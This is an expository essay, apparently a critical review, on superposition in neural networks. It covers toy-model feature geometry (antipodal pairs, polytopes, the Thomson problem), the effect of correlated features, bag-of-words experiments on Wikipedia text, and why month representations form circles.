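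The accuracy test doesn't detect the problem. A vector overlaps more with itself than with any different vector of the same length, so one hundred random unit vectors with zero biases would score 100 out of 100 without any training. The trained networks score lower because their vectors have unequal lengths, and Roe and Goldstein note that mistakes happen when a neighboring vector is slightly longer. Training with background features does somewhat favor spreading the directions out, because an even spread around the circle has half the noise variance of pointing every vector the same way. But even with that spread, switching on one feature at strength 1 produces false outputs on the other 99 whose squares add up to 49.

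This experiment is more open to the charge of circularity than the 2022 one. In 2022, the ReLU and the sparsity of the data had to reduce the penalty for overlap before sharing a dimension could give a lower loss. Here the experimenters removed most of that penalty by leaving the false outputs out of the loss, then found that features overlap heavily. The finding that a linear network can pack dozens of features into a plane is therefore mostly built into the setup. The authors reply that another mechanism would deal with the interference, but the experiment replaces that mechanism with a training loss that is already restricted to the relevant feature.

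Their more general point, that the need for a ReLU depends on the loss, has better support in Linda and Phil's work. Roe and Goldstein motivated their loss partly by cross-entropy, which uses only the probability that a network assigns to the correct answer. But the probabilities of all the answers sum to one, so a false output for a wrong answer lowers the correct answer's probability and raises the loss. The linear networks that Linda and Phil trained with cross-entropy therefore had to keep wrong answers down, and they still gave five features distinct directions in two dimensions, at least when only one feature was active at a time.

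## Regular polytopes from interchangeable features

With more features and more dimensions, the 2022 network arranged its features in triangles, tetrahedra and pentagons as well as antipodal pairs. Elhage and colleagues described these shapes as polytopes, which generalize polygons and polyhedra to any number of dimensions. They studied them mainly in "uniform superposition", where all features are independent and have the same importance and density. The features are then interchangeable, because swapping two of them changes neither the data nor the loss.

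### The uniform experiment

The network had 400 features and 30 hidden dimensions, and every importance weight was 1. Elhage and colleagues trained it at many feature densities and estimated the number of stored features by adding up the squared lengths ‖Wᵢ‖². Dividing 30 by this sum gives the average number of dimensions per stored feature. As the features became sparser, this average fell unevenly, with flat stretches at 1 and at 1/2. The stretch at 1/2 covered a wide range of densities, and there the network stored about 60 features as antipodal pairs, one pair per dimension. The exact sizes hardly matter as long as features far outnumber dimensions, and doubling the hidden dimensions doubles the number of features stored.

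An average can hide differences between features, so they also gave each feature a dimensionality of its own:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²

The sum runs over all features, including i itself, and Ŵᵢ is again Wᵢ rescaled to length one. In an antipodal pair of unit vectors, each feature has a squared overlap of 1 with itself and 1 with its partner, so D = 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. In an equilateral triangle, the directions are 120° apart and overlap by −1/2, so each feature has D = 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3. When Elhage and colleagues plotted every feature separately, the dropped features were at 0 and the rest clustered at these fractions and a few others.

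| Dimensionality | Shape | Features | Dimensions | Any angle below 90°? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3/4 | tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | no |
| 2/3 | triangle | 3 | 2 | no |
| 1/2 | antipodal pair | 2 | 1 | no |
| 2/5 | pentagon | 5 | 2 | yes |
| 3/8 | square antiprism | 8 | 3 | yes |

A square antiprism is a cube with one face twisted by 45°. Each fraction is the number of dimensions divided by the number of features. This holds for any unit vectors that form a tight frame, meaning that their squared overlaps with a direction add up to the same total for every direction. For k unit vectors in d dimensions, that total is k/d, so every feature has D = d/k.

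A cluster at 2/5 therefore doesn't prove that the network has formed a pentagon. A triangle plus two perpendicular vectors in the same plane is also a tight frame of five vectors in two dimensions, so it gives every feature 2/5 as well. Likewise, any tight frame of 60 unit vectors in 30 dimensions gives every feature 1/2, whether or not it contains antipodal pairs. To identify the shapes, one has to look at the individual overlaps, as Elhage and colleagues did by drawing graphs of which features interfere with which.

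They also observed that the dimensionalities add up to the number of hidden dimensions, m, when the features are "packed efficiently" in some sense. Fred Zhang, then a PhD student at Berkeley, explained this in a comment on the paper using leverage, a quantity from numerical linear algebra. The leverage of feature i is the largest share it can have of the features' total squared projection onto any one direction. Leverages always add up to the rank of W, which is at most m. Dimensionality is feature i's share along its own direction, so it can't exceed the leverage, and the dimensionalities can't add up to more than m. Shi and colleagues point out that dimensionality is the same quantity as the capacity defined by Scherlis and colleagues, who had proved the same bound. Scherlis and colleagues had also shown that the sum reaches the rank only if the features fall into mutually perpendicular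 groups, each a tight frame.

### Spreading points on a sphere

In 1904 the physicist J. J. Thomson considered how electric charges that repel one another would arrange themselves, which is now called the Thomson problem. *Efficient Searches for Low-Energy Structures in Clusters with Thousands of Particles* (2026) describes it as finding the lowest-energy state of N identical charges confined to the surface of a sphere. Four charges form a tetrahedron, and eight form a square antiprism, not a cube. The antiprism is an obscure shape, so its appearance among the trained features suggested a connection to the Thomson problem.

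Elhage and colleagues derived one by sorting the inputs according to how many features are active:

L = (1 − p)ⁿL₀ + p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹L₁ + p²(1 − p)ⁿ⁻²L₂ + …

Here Lₖ adds up the average loss over every possible set of k active features. L₀ is the loss on an empty input, which only penalizes positive biases. With equal importances, the one-active term is

L₁ = Σᵢ E[(xᵢ − ReLU(‖Wᵢ‖²xᵢ + bᵢ))²] + Σᵢ≠ⱼ E[ReLU(Wⱼ·Wᵢxᵢ + bⱼ)²]

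The first sum is the error on the active feature, and the second is the false output on all the others. Now suppose that the biases are zero, that a fixed number of features have length 1, and that the rest have length 0. The first sum is then constant, at 1/3 for each dropped feature. Since the average of xᵢ² for an active feature is also 1/3, the second becomes

(1/3) Σᵢ≠ⱼ ReLU(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

Minimizing this means placing points on a sphere so that they repel one another. Unlike electric charges, which repel at every distance, the stored features stop repelling once they are 90° apart, because the ReLU removes negative interference.

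Keeping only the one-active term is a good approximation when most inputs contain at most one active feature. In the uniform experiment at p = 0.05, the average input has 20 active features. Elhage and colleagues reply that features often interfere with only a few others, which makes multiple interference rarer and the one-active term more important. This reply is reasonable, but it relies on the division of features into small groups to justify the approximation, so the approximation can't also explain why the groups are small.

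### Symmetry and small groups

Interchangeable features make symmetric arrangements natural candidates for the optimum, because there is no obvious reason to give one feature more room than another. *Conic optimization for extremal geometry* (2025) notes that some highly symmetric arrangements of a few points are optimal for a broad class of energies. For example, the vertices of an icosahedron are the best arrangement of twelve points on an ordinary sphere for many of these energies. Such results suggest that regular shapes don't depend on the fine details of the loss, though one would have to check whether the class includes an energy that is zero for points more than 90° apart. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) proves, without reference to training, that regular polygons are critical points of the toy model's loss, meaning points where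 its slope is zero.

However, a symmetric problem can have an asymmetric solution. Interchangeability guarantees only that relabeling the features of one optimal arrangement gives another optimal arrangement. In the uniform experiment, the network stores some features and drops others that are identical to them. Symmetry also doesn't explain why features in a 30-dimensional space form shapes with one, two or three dimensions when a single regular shape could span all 30.

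Elhage and colleagues described the division into small shapes but only guessed at its cause. Many solutions of the Thomson problem are tegum products, shapes made by placing smaller ones in perpendicular subspaces. For example, five charges on a sphere form a triangle around the equator with one charge at each pole. The trained features clustered at 2/3 and 1/2, as expected if the triangle and the pair are separate, and not at 3/5, the value for five features spread evenly over three dimensions. Elhage and colleagues suggested that separation might help because interference among many features at once could greatly increase the loss.

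Part of this division follows from the ReLU. If no two stored features are less than 90° apart and the biases are zero, inactive features receive only zero or negative interference, so their outputs are exactly zero, however many features are active. By a standard result in linear algebra, at most 2m vectors in m dimensions can meet this angle condition, and they always divide into perpendicular groups, each with at most one more vector than it has dimensions. So 60 features in 30 dimensions must form 30 antipodal pairs, and five features in three dimensions must form either a pair and a triple or two pairs and a single.

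The remaining errors occur when features in the same group are active together. Suppose two features overlap by −a. When both are active, the first has an error equal to the smaller of x₁ and ax₂, and likewise for the second. The two squared errors together average 2a²/3 − a³/3. Adding this up for a regular simplex, the shape with k + 1 equally spaced points in k dimensions, gives a loss of approximately

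p² · [1/3 + (k − 1)/(6k²)]

when p is small. An antipodal pair (k = 1) has a loss of p²/3, a triangle 0.375p² and a tetrahedron about 0.370p². Each of these groups stores exactly one feature more than its dimensions could hold at right angles, and the pair does so at the lowest loss. Pairs also store the most features per dimension. Both facts help to explain why the curve in the uniform experiment is flat at 1/2 for so long.

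The same calculation shows that an equilateral triangle isn't the optimum for three equal, sparse features in two dimensions. Elhage and colleagues write that it seems the unsurprising optimum, and they left it out of the comparison behind their phase diagram for that case. Storing two features as a pair and giving the third its own dimension has a loss of p²/3, compared with 3p²/8 for the triangle, even though this treats identical features differently. (Small adjustments to the lengths and biases only matter at higher powers of p.) The triangle is still a local minimum, since slightly changing its angles raises the loss. Some of the triangles in trained networks may therefore be places where training got stuck, while others may be optimal at densities too high for this approximation.

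*Spectral Superposition* (2026) starts from the observation that trained networks use nearly all their capacity. It assumes that the dimensionalities add up to the rank, and proves that every feature direction is then an eigenvector of WWᵀ, meaning this matrix stretches it without turning it. Features with different stretching factors must be perpendicular, and features with the same factor form a tight frame. This separates triangles (factor 3/2) from antipodal pairs (factor 2). But all 30 pairs have the same factor, so this part of the argument doesn't separate one pair from another. Many other tight frames of 60 vectors meet the same condition.

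The activation function also affects the size of the groups. Shi and colleagues observe that the quadratic model of Scherlis and colleagues tends to form one large block of overlapping features where the ReLU network forms small polytopes. This fits the explanation above, because the quadratic loss penalizes negative overlaps as much as positive ones and so gives no advantage to angles above 90°.

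### The pentagon with one unequal feature

A network that stores more than 2m features has to place some of them less than 90° apart. The pentagon is the simplest case, with neighboring features 72° apart and an overlap of 0.31. With biases fixed at 0 and lengths at 1, the false outputs in the one-active term add up to about 0.32p. That is hardly better than storing two antipodal pairs and dropping the fifth feature, which has a loss of p/3. But a negative bias can remove most of the positive interference, and longer vectors can make up for the signal lost to the bias. With a bias of roughly −0.25, the loss falls to about 0.08p. This is why the trained pentagons lie off the unit circle.

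Elhage and colleagues used the pentagon to see what happens when features stop being interchangeable. They trained networks with five features in two dimensions at p = 0.05 and varied the density of one feature. The other features moved away from it when it was denser and towards it when it was sparser. The pentagon stretched gradually until that feature became sparse enough, then collapsed into two antipodal pairs, with that feature dropped.

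The authors tracked the loss of both arrangements through the change and confirmed that the two curves cross, as they do at the boundary between dropping and sharing in the two-feature case. The collapse is therefore an entailed finding, at least for the arrangements compared. Its cause is also fairly clear. Making one feature rarer reduces the loss from dropping it, while the other four still interfere with one another if they stay in a pentagon.

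Exact regularity depends on an equality that the experimenter put into the data. Elhage and colleagues thought superposition in real networks was almost certainly non-uniform, and that there was a good chance the geometry was at least partly peculiar to their toy model. They still found the experiment promising, because the unequal case looked like a stretched version of the equal one with occasional jumps. That is modest support, since only one of the five features differed from the rest. Features in a language model would presumably all differ in frequency. They would also be correlated, and Prieto and colleagues found that correlations can produce clusters and circles.

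### Local minima, jumps and selected runs

The loss determines which arrangement is best, but a training run may not reach it. Physicists face the same difficulty with the Thomson problem. *Efficient Searches for Low-Energy Structures in Clusters with Thousands of Particles* still reported better arrangements than any found before, using a search that repeatedly changes a structure and then lowers its energy again. The search also involved adding and removing particles and imposing symmetries, which ordinary gradient descent does not do.

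Features in the uniform network change arrangement abruptly during training. Elhage and colleagues tracked the dimensionality of every feature in one network that ended up with only antipodal pairs. The values hardly moved for long periods, and then several features jumped to new values or swapped places. The loss dropped at the same moments, slightly at the first jump and more at the second. The researchers suspected that the smooth loss curves of larger models are made up of many such jumps. Jeffrey Wu and Dan Mossing at OpenAI reproduced the clusters and the jumps.

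McGrath proposed that the jumps are moves between local minima, since he had found two separate minima even with two features in one dimension. The plots could also show gradient descent slowing down on a nearly flat part of the loss surface and speeding up when it reaches a steeper part, with no minimum to escape. A run needs noise, such as the randomness of the training examples, to leave a true local minimum. One could therefore test the two explanations by restarting a run just before a jump and training it on the exact expected loss, which has no such noise.

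Runs can also reach the same shape by different routes. With six features in three dimensions, divided into two correlated sets of three, Elhage and colleagues often obtained an octahedron. Some runs passed through an antiprism, while others formed antipodal pairs earlier. The researchers presumed the route depended on which shape the features happened to be closest to at that stage.

Some of the published pictures show the best of many runs, which may not be typical. Networks with two hidden dimensions were much harder to optimize than those with three, so for the pentagon experiment the authors trained each network several times and kept the one with the lowest loss. For a variant with ten features, five neurons and a ReLU on the hidden layer, they trained 1,000 networks at each setting and showed the best one. They say that typical solutions are often similar to the best. Selecting the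 best run is a sensible way to estimate the minimum of the loss, and the discarded runs showed the losses of the competing shapes. But somebody who wants to know what gradient descent usually produces would need the shapes from all 1,000 runs.

Tom Henighan and Chris Olah, who co-wrote the paper, added in a later comment that the number of features competing for the same dimensions strongly affects how clean the shapes are. The shapes were often cleaner with more competing features, especially at high sparsity, and with longer training. They called the competition "pressure" and said it needed more investigation. One plausible explanation is that a network with 400 features to choose from can store exactly the number that completes its shapes, whereas a network with 47 features in 30 dimensions has to either store a number that leaves some shapes incomplete or drop a few features. If so,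 the clean shapes in the uniform experiment are partly a result of supplying far more features than the network could store.

### Regularities without training

Some geometric regularities appear in codes that nobody has trained. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, consider the interference that a linear readout picks up when it recovers each feature at its correct strength. Averaged over all pairs of features, the squared interference can't be lower than

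(n − m) / (m(n − 1))

Researchers have taken closeness to this floor as evidence that training found an efficient arrangement. Yet when Borobia and colleagues filled matrices with independent random numbers, all seven had an interference between 1.0000 and 1.0005 times the floor under the best linear readout. The reason is the leverage that Zhang had connected to feature dimensionality. Writing hᵢ for the leverage of feature i, the ratio to the floor is

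m / (n(n − m)) · (Σᵢ 1/hᵢ − n)

and it equals 1 exactly when all features have the same leverage. In a large random code they very nearly do.

Thirty antipodal pairs in 30 dimensions also reach the floor exactly, since every feature has leverage 1/2. A random code of the same small size has an average ratio of about 1.07, so this measure hardly distinguishes the two. A feature in a pair has an overlap of −1 with its partner and 0 with the other 58, while a feature in the random code typically has an overlap of about 0.18, positive or negative, with each of the other 59. Only the antipodal pairs keep inactive outputs at zero behind a ReLU. Evidence for the toy model's geometry therefore has to come from the pattern and sign of the overlaps, because random codes also spread features evenly.

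Borobia and colleagues also measured 40 published weight matrices, mostly from sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to estimate a model's features. All were further from the floor than random matrices of the same shape, with ratios between 1.0055 and 1.2018. Autoencoders trained in the same way on a randomly initialized copy of one model stayed close to the floor in all ten layers tested, with ratios between 1.0038 and 1.0065. So something the model had learned moved the autoencoders' matrices away from the floor, making their geometry less even than that of random matrices.

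The same authors trained 400 small networks of their own and found a ratio of 1.0002 with a fourth-power loss, but ratios between 18.6 and 32.3 with squared error. The formula suggests that dropped features could cause the higher ratios, because a dropped feature has a leverage near zero, which makes 1/hᵢ very large. In the 2022 uniform experiment, the 60 features stored as pairs are at the floor when taken alone, but including the 340 dropped features would also make the ratio very large.

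Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, keep the 2022 equations but replace accurate reconstruction with an easier goal. Their features are either 0 or 1, and the network only has to give a positive output for the active ones and zero for the rest. They prove, without training anything, that several kinds of weights do this with a suitable bias. If the directions nearly form a tight frame and no two overlap much, recovery succeeds with high probability on random inputs with up to about m/log n active features. If recovery must succeed on every input with a given number of active features, the guarantee weakens to on the order of √(m/log n) active features for random Gaussian weights and √m for equiangular tight frames, in which all overlaps have the same magnitude.

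In all these constructions, the overlaps are small and roughly equal in size, and the biases are slightly negative and nearly equal across features. Ivanitskiy and colleagues note that trained toy networks often end up with similar weights when the features are numerous and sparse. They also prove that, in an equiangular tight frame with more than m + 1 features, at most one feature has overlaps that are predominantly positive or predominantly negative. These larger frames therefore cannot have the purely negative interference of the triangle and the tetrahedron, so a negative bias has to remove the positive interference.

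An antipodal pair has the largest possible overlap, so the theorems about small overlaps don't apply to it. The 2022 network formed this arrangement over a wider range of densities than any other.

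## Replacing independent features with words that co-occur

The loss from sharing a dimension scales with p² only when features are independent, and words in real text aren't. A passage that mentions December is more likely than most to mention Christmas. Correlation changes how often two overlapping features are active together, which changes the loss from overlap, and in some cases it makes interference helpful.

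### Features that switch on together

Elhage and colleagues tried two simple departures from independence. In a correlated set, one random draw determines whether all the features are zero or none are, while the values of the active features stay independent. In an anticorrelated set, at most one feature is active at a time. They trained networks with two hidden dimensions so that they could draw the weight vectors in a plane. Correlated features ended up at right angles to each other if there was room. With less room, they pointed in similar directions, and with less still, they merged into a single direction. Anticorrelated features tended to overlap, especially by pointing in opposite directions.

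Most of this order follows from the model's assumptions, because an antipodal pair produces an error only when both of its features are active. If the features never occur together, the pair has zero loss. If they always occur together, the error occurs with probability p, which is also how often a dropped feature would be active, so sparsity no longer makes the loss from sharing a dimension small relative to the loss from dropping a feature.

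The preference for positive overlap is less obvious because it depends on the lengths of the weight vectors. Take two features that always switch on together, with zero biases. If the vectors have length 1, each feature's average squared error is 0.083p when they are 60° apart and 0.063p when they are 120° apart. Allowing the lengths to change reverses the order. At 60°, half of the partner's value leaks into each output, and since the partner is always positive when the feature is on, the leak supplies part of the signal. The squared lengths can then shrink to about 0.69, which reduces the error to 0.018p. At 120° the vectors have to grow instead, and the error falls only to 0.041p.

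Merging follows from the same kind of calculation. If only one dimension is available for such a pair, storing it antipodally or dropping one feature gives a loss of p/3. Storing the sum and outputting the average (x₁ + x₂)/2 for both features gives a loss of p/12. McGrath found this "confused" code for dense independent features. For perfectly correlated features, it has a lower loss than both alternatives at any sparsity.

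Elhage and colleagues trained networks on six features in three correlated pairs to see how the features merge. On very sparse data, the features formed a hexagon, with the features in each pair side by side. As the data became denser, the features in each pair moved together, and on very dense data the network did the same as principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions along which the data vary most. Elhage and colleagues concluded that PCA and superposition are complementary strategies that trade off against each other. A larger network with two correlated sets kept the features within each set nearly at right angles, even though the whole network was in superposition. If real networks do this, a researcher could treat the features as free of superposition on inputs where only one set is active.

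Correlations between features also help determine which ones share a dimension. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) trained ten toy networks on each of several data distributions and measured how closely the angles between particular features matched from one network to another. The correlation between two networks' angles was 0.17 or 0.18 when the features were uncorrelated, between 0.25 and 0.47 when they were correlated in pairs, and between 0.80 and 0.92 when correlations ran across all features. So the random seed mostly determines which uncorrelated features share a dimension, whereas strong correlations in the data nearly determine the arrangement before training.

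The correlations in the 2022 data are still stipulated. They are also crude, because the features in a set are either all on or all off. Prieto and colleagues add that every principal component of these data carries significant variance. Two features in the same set switch on together, but their values differ, and a network that merges them can't recover the difference.

### Bag-of-words vectors from Wikipedia

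Prieto and colleagues took their correlations from text. They call their framework Bag-of-Words Superposition, after the practice of describing a text by the words it contains, ignoring their order. Its main dataset comes from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, divided into records (lines or paragraphs). The vocabulary is the 10,000 most frequent words, excluding prepositions and other very common words. Each sample covers a block of 20 consecutive records, and its j-th entry is 1 if word j occurs anywhere in the block and 0 otherwise. This gave 1,621,198 training samples and 180,133 validation samples.

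The researchers trained the 2022 network on these vectors, keeping its tied weights, bias and final ReLU and using squared error as the loss. They used no importance weights, so a frequent word affects the loss more only because it varies more. For comparison, they also trained the version without a ReLU.

The samples come from every contiguous block of 20 records, so neighboring samples probably overlap heavily. If they do, and if the validation samples were chosen at random, much of the validation text also appears in the training data. This would mostly affect scores on rare words, and would affect the overall geometry much less.

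### When interference carries the signal

Before the ReLU, the network's output for feature i is

‖Wᵢ‖² xᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ) xⱼ + bᵢ

The first term is the feature's own signal and the second is the interference. Leave the ReLU out for now, and measure every feature from its average, which the best bias takes care of. If C is the covariance matrix of the features, the expected loss is

tr[(Id − WᵀW) C (Id − WᵀW)]

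where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. For independent features of equal variance, C is a multiple of the identity, and this becomes the loss from which it followed that overlap never pays in a linear network. For any other C, the best WᵀW is the projection P onto the top m principal components, and the loss that remains is the sum of the smaller n − m eigenvalues of C.

Now suppose that C has rank at most m, meaning that the features vary in no more than m independent ways. All the data then lie in the space that P projects onto, so P leaves every sample unchanged. Written out for feature i, Px = x becomes

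Pᵢᵢ xᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ Pᵢⱼ xⱼ = xᵢ, and therefore Σⱼ≠ᵢ Pᵢⱼ xⱼ = (1 − Pᵢᵢ) xᵢ

The interference is proportional to the feature's own value and equals the shortfall in the feature's own signal. Prieto and colleagues call this constructive interference.

For example, suppose a model represents three features in two dimensions, and x₃ always equals x₁ + x₂. The projection matrix has 2/3 in each diagonal entry, −1/3 for the overlap between features 1 and 2, and 1/3 for the overlap of either with feature 3. The interference on feature 1 is then (x₃ − x₂)/3, which equals x₁/3. Feature 1 itself contributes 2x₁/3, so the output is exactly x₁. The same happens for the other two features, so the model recovers all three values perfectly without a ReLU, however dense the features are.

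This is superposition under the definition by overlap and recovery, and Prieto and colleagues call it *linear superposition* because a linear readout recovers the features. Elhage and colleagues, by contrast, used PCA as their baseline without superposition. The disagreement is partly about what to count. The example has three features, but only two quantities vary independently, so one could equally say that the network just stores x₁ and x₂, from which the third can be worked out. When the rank condition holds exactly, the network never holds more than m independent quantities, so it represents more features than dimensions only if redundant features are counted.

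Word counts don't satisfy the condition exactly. A few topics account for much of the variation, but every word also varies on its own, so the projection leaves an error that can make absent words appear present. A ReLU with a negative bias can remove some of this error. Constructive interference and filtering can therefore work together in the same network, and Prieto and colleagues don't claim to have worked out mathematically when each dominates.

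### The weight-norm argument

Prieto and colleagues argue that weight decay, which penalizes squared weights during training, favors the linear solution even in a network with a ReLU. A network that filters out interference needs vectors of length about 1 for the features it stores, so its sum of squared weights, ‖W‖², is about as large as the number of stored features, and reaches n if it stores them all. For the linear solution, ‖W‖² equals the trace of the projection P. A projection onto m dimensions has m eigenvalues equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0, so ‖W‖² is m however many features there are.

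The argument is sound as a comparison between those two solutions, but it doesn't favor the projection over every alternative. A code that gives each of the m most frequent words its own dimension also has a squared norm of m. The projection is better than that code because it leaves less variance unexplained, and that advantage comes from the covariance.

A tight bottleneck favors the projection even without weight decay. Filtering by antipodal pairs uses half a dimension per feature. With 200 dimensions and 10,000 words, such pairs would store 400 words and reconstruct the other 9,600 as their averages. A projection onto 200 components gives nearly every word a partial reconstruction from its topic.

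Weight decay seems to have the opposite effect in another toy model. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) counts a feature as represented if its vector is longer than 1/2. Nearly all features meet this threshold under small weight decay, but only about m of them do under large weight decay, which the paper calls weak superposition. The two findings are compatible because the penalty reduces the total squared norm in both cases. But the count would fail to detect linear superposition. If 10,000 words shared 1,000 dimensions evenly through a projection, each vector would have a squared length of 0.1, and so a length of about 0.32, and none would be counted.

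### Twelve months on a synthetic circle

Prieto and colleagues first tested the idea on 12 binary features that imitate the months. For each sample, they pick a time of year, expressed as an angle θ with a little random noise, and switch on each month with a probability that depends on how close it is to θ. The log-odds that month k is on are β cos(θ − 2πk/12) + b, with defaults β = 5 and b = −2. They draw the months independently given θ, but because all 12 share the same θ, neighboring months tend to appear together and opposite months hardly ever do.

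With fewer than six hidden dimensions, the ReLU network arranged the months in a circle, as the linear network did at every size below 12. From six to ten dimensions, it stored the months in antipodal pairs. With 12 dimensions, each month had its own dimension.

This change is predictable without training. At the default settings, about 4.3 months are on in an average sample, which is far from sparse. But opposite months are on together in only about 0.5% of samples, compared with about 13% for independent features of the same density. Representing opposite months as an antipodal pair therefore causes almost no error. The table compares the expected loss of such pairs with that of the linear projection. The comparison ignores the blur and lets the bias fill in the average of any month that a code drops.

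| Hidden dimensions | Projection, no ReLU | Antipodal pairs, other months dropped |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.96 | 1.86 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| 6 | 0.47 | 0.06 |

Twelve months make six pairs, so six dimensions can hold all of them, and the loss of the pair code drops sharply there. At five dimensions the two codes have nearly equal losses, and a ReLU would lower the loss of the projection somewhat. The switch from a circle to pairs is an entailed finding, at least between these two codes. Training adds the finding that gradient descent reaches the better code in both ranges.

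The table also shows that the exact rank condition never holds here. Prieto and colleagues describe the data as having a rank-2 correlation structure, but drawing each month at random adds variation in all 12 directions, so even projecting onto two components leaves about a third of the total variance unexplained. When they repeated the experiment with features arranged on a figure of eight and on a sphere, the linear and ReLU networks again looked alike at two and three dimensions and differed at larger sizes.

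### Clusters, months and the Beatles

For the Wikipedia data, the researchers plotted the 10,000 weight vectors with UMAP, which draws high-dimensional points in a plane while trying to keep neighbors together. They used a language model to sort the 4,000 most frequent words into categories, corrected the result by hand, and colored the words by category. With 200 hidden dimensions, the words formed distinct clusters, such as verbs, proper names and sports. The science cluster contained smaller groups for medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology. The clustering was weaker at 800 dimensions but returned with weight decay, as the norm argument predicts. Two other plotting methods also showed clusters. All of this evidence is visual, and measuring the degree of clustering at each size would support the claim about weight decay better than plots do.

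A network can cluster words sensibly while storing them poorly. Words with an R² below 0.3 still lay in sensible clusters, because a rare word can get its position from the words around it while most of its own variation is lost. Such words fail the recovery half of the definition of superposition at any strict tolerance. Finding the same clusters in a language model would therefore not show that the model represents each word accurately.

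The months again formed a circle. In the Wikipedia data, January occurs more often with February and December than with August, and PCA on the 12 month columns of the raw data shows a circle before any training. PCA on the month vectors of a ReLU network with 1,000 dimensions also shows one. The vectors for seasonal words point towards those for their months, so "December" adds to the output for "Christmas". When all the months are present, their contributions to "Christmas" nearly cancel.

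Prieto and colleagues tested whether the months are in linear superposition by training a linear readout on the hidden layer. It recovered the months with an R² of 0.98, and no two months were orthogonal. This is a weak check, because two trained vectors almost never have an inner product of exactly zero, and a month with almost a whole dimension to itself would also give an R² close to 1. They also found that the months become nearly orthogonal as the hidden layer grows, well before the rarer Roman numerals do.

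The test with "Beatles" is more informative because it shows that interference can help the network reconstruct a word. When the researchers switched on "Beatles" alone, the network produced almost no output for it, although the word had an R² above 0.5 on real samples. If interference were only noise, the network would reconstruct the word best when no other word was present. Instead, the other words improved its reconstruction in 81% of the validation samples containing it. When the same kind of context occurred without "Beatles", the negative bias and the ReLU kept the output low, so it takes both the word and its context to overcome the bias. A model with independent features cannot produce this pattern, because the context would carry no information about the word. The surnames of the band members behave in the same way, as does "mbar", a unit of pressure, which the network reconstructs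 with help from words like "barometric".

In a network with 800 dimensions, Prieto and colleagues found 522 words that a linear readout recovers with an R² of at least 0.5, and 4,073 that need a nonlinear readout to reach that threshold. The 522 are the most frequent words. Since there are fewer of them than dimensions, linear superposition alone doesn't let the network represent more features than dimensions at this threshold. It does so through the nonlinear cases, where the ReLU is essential, as it was in the 2022 toy models. Correlations help with many of those words too, as the "Beatles" example shows, but the result does not support replacing the old account with PCA.

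The researchers repeated the main experiment on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, using non-overlapping blocks of ten records. Semantic clusters appeared again, as did a circle of calendar words (months according to the text, days of the week according to the figure's caption). They also trained a small transformer to list, at each position, all the words that had appeared so far. It too formed clusters and an ordered circle of months, although it was trained with cross-entropy loss and had attention and nonlinear layers.

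### Other reasons for a circle

Researchers have found that language models arrange the days of the week and the months in circles, in calendar order. *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*, a forum post, argued that the order was the interesting part and that the superposition hypothesis did not explain it, since the hypothesis posits sparse codes whose vectors have no important structure beyond correlations. The bag-of-words results weaken this argument, because calendar order can itself come from correlations.

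But some circles arise where no inputs are correlated. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to add whole numbers modulo 113, as on a clock with 113 hours. Each pair of numbers appears only once in the data, so no pair occurs more often than any other, yet the learned vectors contain circles. They explain these circles by distinguishing two kinds of feature. A *presence-coding* feature records whether something is there, such as the word "cat", and a linear classifier can detect it. A *value-coding* feature records a quantity that a linear map can read off, such as a coordinate or the cosine of an angle. The network needs sines and cosines to do modular addition, and plotting the numbers by those values gives a circle whether or not anything is in superposition.

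They tested this by removing parts of the learned vectors. Keeping only the sine and cosine directions left 94% of the answers correct, and removing only those directions left 3%. A second network, trained to give the compass direction from one American city to another, was 98% accurate before any removal, 93% with only the vector directions that encode the coordinates, and 22% without them. The shape of a circle or map in a language model therefore doesn't by itself show whether the model calculates with it or whether it is a by-product of compression.

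A third explanation doesn't require a shortage of dimensions. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) studied word embeddings trained only on how often pairs of words occur together. For two months, this frequency depends mostly on how far apart they are in the year. If it depends only on that distance, each row of the months' co-occurrence matrix is the row above shifted by one place. The eigenvectors of any such matrix are sines and cosines, and plotting the months along the slowest-varying pair gives a circle. The proof assumes that the embedding has enough dimensions to hold the whole co-occurrence matrix, so the circle appears even when words don't have to share dimensions.

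The autoencoder is trained to copy its input, so with enough dimensions it gives every word its own dimension and the circle vanishes. Adding dimensions to the embedding doesn't remove the circle, because the circle is part of the co-occurrence table that the embedding is trained to match. Karkada and colleagues found the predicted curves in large language models as well, so a circle of months in such a model is poor evidence that the model is short of dimensions.

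They also deleted all co-occurrences between one month and another. The 1,000-dimensional embeddings of a 25,000-word vocabulary still placed the months in a circle in the right order (the plot leaves out "May"). Words like "ski" and "beach" also follow the seasons, and their co-occurrences with the months were enough to restore the circle. So the circle doesn't need the direct month-to-month correlations that Prieto and colleagues say produce it, although it still comes from the statistics of text. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the argument to other symmetries, including those among the chords in Bach's chorales. These symmetries account for 82% of the chords' co-occurrence structure.

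### Which conclusions depended on independence

The result that overlap can't help a linear network assumed a covariance matrix proportional to the identity. When the eigenvalues are unequal, a linear network gains by overlapping correlated features. The best overlap between two words then depends on how often they appear together, so interference can't be described as noise to minimize.

Regular polytopes depended on features having equal density and importance, as well as being independent. They are not the dominant arrangement in any of the bag-of-words networks. Antipodal pairs did return in the synthetic months, where every feature has the same density, but the data determined which features were paired. Pairing two features still helps when they are rarely active together. For correlated features, the actual probability that both are active replaces p².

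The ReLU still removes false outputs on absent words, and most of the words that the 800-dimensional network recovers would be unreadable at the same standard without a nonlinear readout. Features also still move apart when there is enough room. Shi and colleagues conclude more generally that an observed shape has to be interpreted together with the feature distribution and training objective that produced it.

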